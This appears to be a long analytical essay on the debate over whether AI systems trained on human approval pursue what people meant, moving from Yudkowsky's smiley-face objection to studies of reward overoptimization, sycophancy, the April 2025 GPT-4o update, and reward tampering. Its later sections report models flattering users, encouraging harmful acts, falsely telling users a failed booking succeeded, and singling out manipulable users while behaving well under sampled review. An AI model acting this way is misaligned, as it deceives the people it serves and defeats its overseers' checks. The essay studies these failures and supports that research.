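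Bensinger and Loosemore disagree about Loosemore's second step. A LessWrong reader who took up his question, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, explained that Yudkowsky's machine believes the protests and accepts that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. Suppose its goal is a high score from a happiness recognizer. The machine knows that its makers regret the recognizer, but the drip still earns the score, so it has no false belief to correct. Loosemore counted a design error as a case of faulty reasoning, but choosing the wrong goal is a different mistake from reasoning badly about how to reach a goal, and only bad reasoning conflicts with what the machine knows about its own fallibility.

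His argument works much better for a machine whose goal is to do what a sentence means. Such a machine has to interpret "make people happy," and its makers' horror is excellent evidence about what they meant. Bensinger could accept this and answer that someone must first build a machine with that goal. Hibbard's 2001 machine aimed for a high score from its recognizer, so a richer understanding of people would only have helped it raise that score.

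In a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky called it an extremely good idea for a machine to compare its code with its programmers' intentions, but he repeated his 2001 warning that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to check with its programmers would operate on them before asking. But he had changed the instruction from maximizing satisfaction, which gives the machine a reason to operate, to getting permission before every action, which forbids it to operate without asking. The second instruction is safer, which supports Loosemore's view that design matters, but the added safety comes from a person's choice of instruction.

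Loosemore blamed all the disaster stories on one type of design, which he called Canonical Logical AI. It stores explicit statements with clear meanings and calculates which action has the highest expected utility. He preferred swarm relaxation, in which huge numbers of small units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. In such a mind, no single line of code holds the goal, so no single error can ruin it. He observed that nobody had ever built a logical machine with general intelligence, while about seven billion human minds of the other type already existed. Those minds show that a swarm can be intelligent, but they are less reassuring about how one would use unlimited power.

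Today's language models are neural networks, so they are closer to Loosemore's swarms than to his logical machines. They also understand ordinary English well, which reopened the question of what Yudkowsky had predicted.

### Two meanings of learning

In October 2022, commenters on an essay by Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued about the smiley faces. One pointed out that "learning human values" can mean two things. It can mean that engineers train a recognizer while the machine is still weak and make the recognizer's output the machine's goal, as Hibbard proposed. It can also mean that a superintelligence learns what humans value as part of learning about the world, with no effect on its own goals. On this reading, Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard was that the recognizer would learn something as shallow as smiles, but neural networks had since learned much subtler concepts.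 The commenter did not expect Hibbard's plan to work as written, but thought Yudkowsky had given the wrong reason.

Another reader replied that people at MIRI had been explaining for a decade that the machine would know what people wanted but would not care. This reader thought Hibbard's plan would still fail, partly because a recognizer trained on human labels would learn what looks happy to the labelers, and a machine that pursued this would get very good at fooling them.

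A third reader quoted *Magical Categories*, in which Yudkowsky had written that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication." By communication he meant conveying the boundaries of a category such as "good," which an AI could not fully learn from any training data available in its childhood. The defender conceded that this was a better quotation for the critics.

In the same post, Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea of making a chess player by showing a neural network winning and losing sequences of moves. That ridicule now looks misplaced. In 2016 DeepMind reported that a network from its Go program AlphaGo, choosing moves without looking ahead, won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, one of the strongest open-source programs. The network had first learned to imitate expert players and then improved by playing against itself. But this success is weaker evidence about Hibbard's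 recognizer than about neural networks, because Go has rules that determine who has won, and there is no such rule for deciding whether a drugged man is happy.

### A value function anyone can consult

A year later, Barnett made a more careful case. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he distinguished understanding human values from what MIRI called value identification, which means producing a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A machine that understands values might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave sensible answers to moral questions, and Barnett thought it approached the judgment of an average person. He concluded that value identification was turning out easier than MIRI had suggested, although getting a machine to pursue the function remained a separate problem.

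Barnett's evidence included a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares described a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things he cared about. Barnett also cited Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 parable about an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until it gets the outcome its user specified. A user who wants his mother out of a burning building specifies only her distance from its center, not that she be alive. The pump also has a Regret Button, and avoids any future in which the user presses it. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him, which counts as success because he never pressed it.

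Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the parable was about how much information a machine's preferences must contain, and that a machine can predict an answer without preferring it. Barnett answered that he had explicitly denied attributing to anyone the view that a superintelligence would have trouble with such predictions.

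The Outcome Pump cannot settle this because it has no mind, so it is not an example of a machine that knows what its user wants but doesn't care. It does support Barnett's narrower point that Yudkowsky thought the content of a wish was hard to specify, as well as hard to get a machine to pursue.

One defender of MIRI pointed out that a programmer can also write a very short instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good, which nobody thinks solves the problem. Critics answered that a stranger would be slow and know nothing of the situation, whereas a language model built into the machine could judge every step with the full context. That is a real advantage, but the machine's goals must still lead it to follow the model's answer. And if the machine searches for the plan the model rates highest, it will tend to find plans that the model wrongly rates highly,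 as it would with any fixed recognizer.

The most useful exchange was about training. A defender of MIRI argued that reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, because false beliefs make it fail at its tasks, but not when it has bad goals. A critic replied that designers can penalize bad behavior in training just as they penalize false predictions. The defender then described a machine that really wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that doing what its designers want will help. It behaves as well as a machine that shares the designers' goal, so training that penalizes bad behavior would not favor one over the other. This is correct, but it does not show that training is likely to produce the machine that wants digits of pi. Another critic asked the defenders how they knew that a language model only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Nobody in the discussion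 could name a measurement that would settle the question.

### What the texts support

Yudkowsky's objection changed little between 2006 and 2011. In each version he made one claim about the recognizer and another about the powerful machine that uses it.

| Text | The recognizer | The powerful machine |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to SL4, 2006 | Several rules fit the same labeled smiles, so it may learn the wrong one. | It can easily tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile. |
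| Book chapter, 2008 | It may put both kinds of face in the same class. | It makes whatever the recognizer accepts. |
| *Magical Categories*, 2008 | Training data cannot fully convey a category such as "good." | Given a perfect concept of a smile, it wires people's faces into smiles. |
| Conference paper, 2011 | Even a million examples may fail to rule out smiley faces. | If they do rule them out, it fills the galaxy with smiling human faces. |

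Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to understand happiness, as the right-hand column shows. He also worried about learning (middle column). He expected engineers to have trouble getting the right concept into the machine early in its development, and he wrote that solving the problem meant going beyond learning from human-labeled examples.

In all four texts, the machine faithfully pursues the goal its makers installed, and the goal is wrong. Neither column contains the claim that MIRI's defenders emphasized in 2023, that a machine's makers could install a correct concept of human good and the machine could still pursue something else. Barnett noticed the same thing about Bensinger's essay, where the genie ignores what the programmers intended because it cares about exactly what they wrote.

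The critics were therefore right that the smiley-face objection included a prediction about learning. Language models have weakened the objection without refuting it, since Yudkowsky mostly said that a recognizer might go wrong, and nobody has tested one against a superintelligence. They have weakened it partly because engineers no longer start from scratch. As Stephen McAleese pointed out in the 2023 discussion, developers build a reward model, the program that scores an AI system's outputs during training, from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. This gives the reward model a much better start at telling a person from a picture of one than a network trained only on labeled faces would have.

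Machines' early skill with language was a bigger surprise. The seed AI in Bensinger's argument had to receive its goals before it could understand them. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised another commenter's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." Bensinger acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected machines to handle language as well as GPT-4 so early. If a machine understands "happiness" years before it can resist correction, its makers can use that understanding when they set its goals. A reader's review of the post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* described this as a change of mind that people on LessWrong had been reluctant to admit.

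Yudkowsky thought the good news was minor. He considered the success of neural networks bad news overall, because nobody can read their goals from their code. He also wanted a superintelligence to have values, such as limiting its impact on the world, that he thought rarely appear in human writing because people do not live by them. A critic replied that people write about such ideas all the time.

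### Following instructions

About a year later, Barnett said he had worded his post carelessly and restated it as a claim about behavior. Around 2015, he wrote, many people on LessWrong expected a general AI to follow a flawed goal to its logical extreme. Language models usually do what the user meant, which is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but weaker evidence about a machine powerful enough to gain by disobeying. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI in the 2023 discussion, granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but asked whether they would still do so under much greater pressure. He said he would change his mind if developers could make models that users cannot trick into misbehaving, without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

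The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book rests almost entirely on what a machine comes to want. They argue that training produces preferences only loosely related to what the trainers rewarded, much as natural selection gave people a taste for energy-rich food and people then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. This goes further than the smiley-face objection, because even if Hibbard's recognizer were perfect, a machine trained with it might end up wanting something other than a high score.

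The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that alien motives would be disastrous in a machine that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. It proposes building machines that follow instructions safely instead, and argues that this leaves more room for error. A machine asked to cheer up a lonely man this afternoon needs a decent idea of happiness, which language models seem to have, but not one reliable enough to guide a search through every possible arrangement of the galaxy. It must still be motivated to stay within the instruction when a more drastic plan would work better, and understanding the instruction does not provide that motivation.

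## What systems trained on human approval have done

Language models learn to follow instructions partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and a program trained on their judgments supplies the reward. RLHF resembles Hibbard's 2001 scheme closely enough to test parts of Yudkowsky's objection, though only in systems far weaker than the superintelligence they argued about.

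### From people's choices to a reward

Developers usually work in four steps:

1. They start with a model that has learned to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and train it to imitate examples of good answers.
2. They have the model write several answers to the same question and ask people, called labelers, which answer is better.
3. They train a reward model to predict the labelers' choices. It gives every answer a score.
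4. They let the language model answer new questions, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the usual formula for the third step:

P(labelers prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

Suppose someone asks how to help a lonely neighbor. Answer A is to invite him to dinner, and answer B is to leave him alone. If the two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that labelers will split evenly. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A 73 percent of the time, and if A scores two points higher, 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labelers' choices.

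In the fourth step, developers often subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's answers differ more from those it gave before. A strange answer then needs a much higher score to offset the penalty.

Training on human approval can make a model much more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT 85 percent of the time over GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training. The figure was 71 percent when GPT-3 first received a few examples of the task. Labelers also preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. But the test measured labelers' approval, which the training had also rewarded, so it could not show whether the answers they preferred were right. Yudkowsky expected a weak machine to please its makers, so these results do not count against his prediction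 about a powerful one.

### How close this comes to Hibbard's scheme

In both methods, engineers first train a program to recognize human approval, then use its output to reward a more capable system. Hibbard wanted the program to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, whereas in the other method it learns from labelers' judgments of answers. Those judgments help when pleasing someone would harm him. Hibbard's program would register a smoker's smile as he lights a cigarette, but a labeler can mark down advice to smoke more. However, labelers usually see only the answer and never learn how the advice turned out, so they may give the same score to good advice and advice that merely sounds good.

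Developers can also collect new judgments and retrain the reward model, which Hibbard's 2004 design allowed but his 2001 design did not. They start with a system that has already learned much of what people have written about happiness. Hibbard's machine would have had to learn most of this from its teachers.

Another difference is that an ordinary chatbot receives no reward while people use it. It has habits that earned high scores in training, but no current score that it could raise by drugging someone. It becomes more like Hibbard's machine when a company uses customers' reactions to train it further.

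### How well models understand well-being

Developers build reward models from language models, so it matters what language models have learned about a good life. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from facts such as their income and health. On a scale that runs up to 10, the models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical regression.

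The models correctly associated health, income and freedom with satisfaction, but they gave too little weight to income and freedom, and most of them gave too much to education. They also missed most of the differences between countries. Their largest errors were about the least satisfied people, and these would be especially harmful in Hibbard's later designs, which give the unhappiest people the most weight.

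The researchers concluded that the models relied on similar wording instead of understanding. They gave the models made-up findings that one absurd experience made people happier and another made them less happy. These experiences included hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion. Three of the four models then gave in-between predictions for experiences whose descriptions fell between the two. This is weak evidence of poor understanding, because a person who knew nothing else about unicorn voices might guess the same way.

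In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?* (2025), language models judged explanations of ideas about well-being. They agreed with people about very good and very bad explanations, but less often about middling ones.

These studies bear on misjudgment, in which a recognizer scores the wrong thing highly. They suggest that engineers could now build a much better judge of happiness than a smile detector, and the newest models may do better than the small ones in the survey study. But neither study used a machine to search for cases the judge would get wrong, which a superintelligence rewarded by that judge would do.

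### More score, worse answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied a weak version of such a search. Human judgments are expensive, so they replaced the labelers with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers the large one would score higher, then optimized a language model to score highly on the smaller ones.

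One way they did this was to have the language model write many answers and keep the one that the small reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the small model's score for the winner kept rising. The true score rose at first and then fell. It followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α reflects the early gains and β the damage from pushing too far. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the true score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes a choice among about 148 answers. At a d of 4, which takes about 24 million answers, it is back to 0, so the winner is no better than an answer picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after trying up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted their results for up to 60,000.

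This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that a recognizer can work well until a machine optimizes too hard for its score. It also supports some of Hibbard's replies. Larger reward models, and those trained on more judgments, withstood more optimization. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model's mistakes more than a smaller one did, although the researchers tested only two sizes.

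Gao and colleagues also calculated how much retraining the reward model should help. When they used reinforcement learning instead of choosing among answers, the true score followed d × (α − β × log d). If developers covered the same distance d in k equal rounds, training a new reward model before each, and α and β stayed the same, the true score would rise by β × d × log k. With β at 0.25 and d at 4, four rounds would add about 1.4 points. This supports Hibbard's decision to let his recognizer keep learning, but Gao and colleagues left the calculation for others to test.

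Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that learn directly from people's choices. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) still describes the 2022 experiment as its closest precedent.

The experiment concerned only misjudgment by the reward model. Its "true" score came from another program, so it left out the mistakes people make when they judge. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expected later systems might be able to, and warned that the paper's formulas could then fail.

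### When the judge prefers agreement

The most studied misjudgment is sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with their mistakes. Shapira and colleagues showed mathematically when approval training makes it worse. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the training, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model agrees with such beliefs 20 percent of the time. The table shows how often it agrees after training if the reward model scores agreeing answers one point higher or lower than the others.

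| Strength of training (β) | Agreeing scores a point higher | Correcting scores a point higher |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 83% | 1% |

The researchers then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they compared 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

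Shapira and colleagues proposed penalizing answers that endorse a false belief by just enough to keep agreement at its original level. In the table's middle column, the penalty would be one point. They proved that this is the smallest correction that works in the ideal case, but did not train a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had earlier reduced sycophancy by penalizing agreement when a program chose among several answers. The penalty requires a second program to detect agreement, and a model trained against this detector may learn kinds of flattery that the detector misses.

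The problem also has sources other than approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. When a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models trained only to predict text mostly kept their answers, but finished models often gave theirs up. Even on the fifth of questions they had answered most firmly, finished models abandoned between 6 and 52 percent of correct answers.

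Sycophancy appeared as soon as developers trained the models to imitate example answers, before any training on people's preferences. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, but in the OLMo 2 models it grew at every stage of training. Most of the models were small and the conversations were very short. Still, the results show that preference training can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it, depending on how developers do it.

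### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

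The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update largely because users in a small trial liked it. The company finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

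Both the users' judgment and the reward were wrong here. This is awkward for Hibbard's 2004 design, in which people correct the recognizer by telling it whether they agree, because the people testing the model approved of the fault. But the episode supports his belief that people can fix such mistakes. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch.

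OpenAI's quick recovery from GPT-4o's fault is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the model flattered people openly and could not stop OpenAI from replacing it. The machine Yudkowsky described would hide its fault until nobody could correct it.

OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Hibbard had made much the same change to his scheme by 2008. The change helps against flattery that people come to regret, but not if the flattery changes what satisfies them.

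### People who believe the flattery

Flattery changes people, at least slightly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

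The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some talked to a sycophantic version and others to a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25 percent more certain that they were in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The study's 2025 preprint also reports an exploratory analysis in which the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

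The chatbot changed how its users saw a conflict and got better ratings from them. This resembles alteration, in which a machine changes people so that they are easier to please. But the researchers had made the chatbot flatter people, so the experiment does not show that a machine will discover this strategy on its own. It also provides little evidence about what a superintelligence could do to someone over years, because the changes were modest and the researchers measured them after a single conversation.

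### Learning to manipulate users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would develop such strategies through training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained by its developers to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate its users. After each round of conversations, they trained it to give more answers like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

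Within a few rounds, the model learned to do harmful things that pleased the simulated users:

- When users of a therapy chatbot wanted to take drugs or commit violence, the model encouraged them.
- When a ticket booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks. The researchers had arranged for users who went ahead to enjoy the experience and give better ratings afterwards.

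The first case is misjudgment, because the users rated bad advice as good. The false booking is closer to tampering, because the user could not see that the booking had failed. In tampering, a machine interferes with the information its judge receives. The last case is a simple form of alteration, because the model influenced what people did so that they would be happier with it. Hibbard feared in 2012 that his own machine would do much the same.

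The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character, encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else sensible advice. A developer who read a random sample of its conversations would find little wrong, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the problem. The experiment is the best experimental support so far for Yudkowsky's warning that good behavior in ordinary circumstances proves little, although the model had no need to plan a deception, because the training had rewarded different behavior with different users.

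Two corrections had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behavior, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the lies but taught the model to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

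Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. When the model gave harmful advice, its reasoning nearly always justified the advice as good for the user. This could be a sign that the model had learned what people value but pursued something else. However, written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the training may also have distorted what the model had learned about what is good for people.

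The experiment had no real users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. They acknowledged that their setup for advice about harmful acts was unrealistic. They pointed to Wen and colleagues (2024), whose experiment with real people found that approval training can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. In an earlier example mentioned by Gao and colleagues, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

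A machine could tamper with the reward mechanism itself instead of misleading the people who judge it. Denison and colleagues (2024) gave language models a series of tasks designed to lead them from sycophancy to this kind of tampering, and the models tampered only very rarely. This is mildly reassuring about those models. A more capable model might find more opportunities to tamper, but the experiment does not show whether it would take them.
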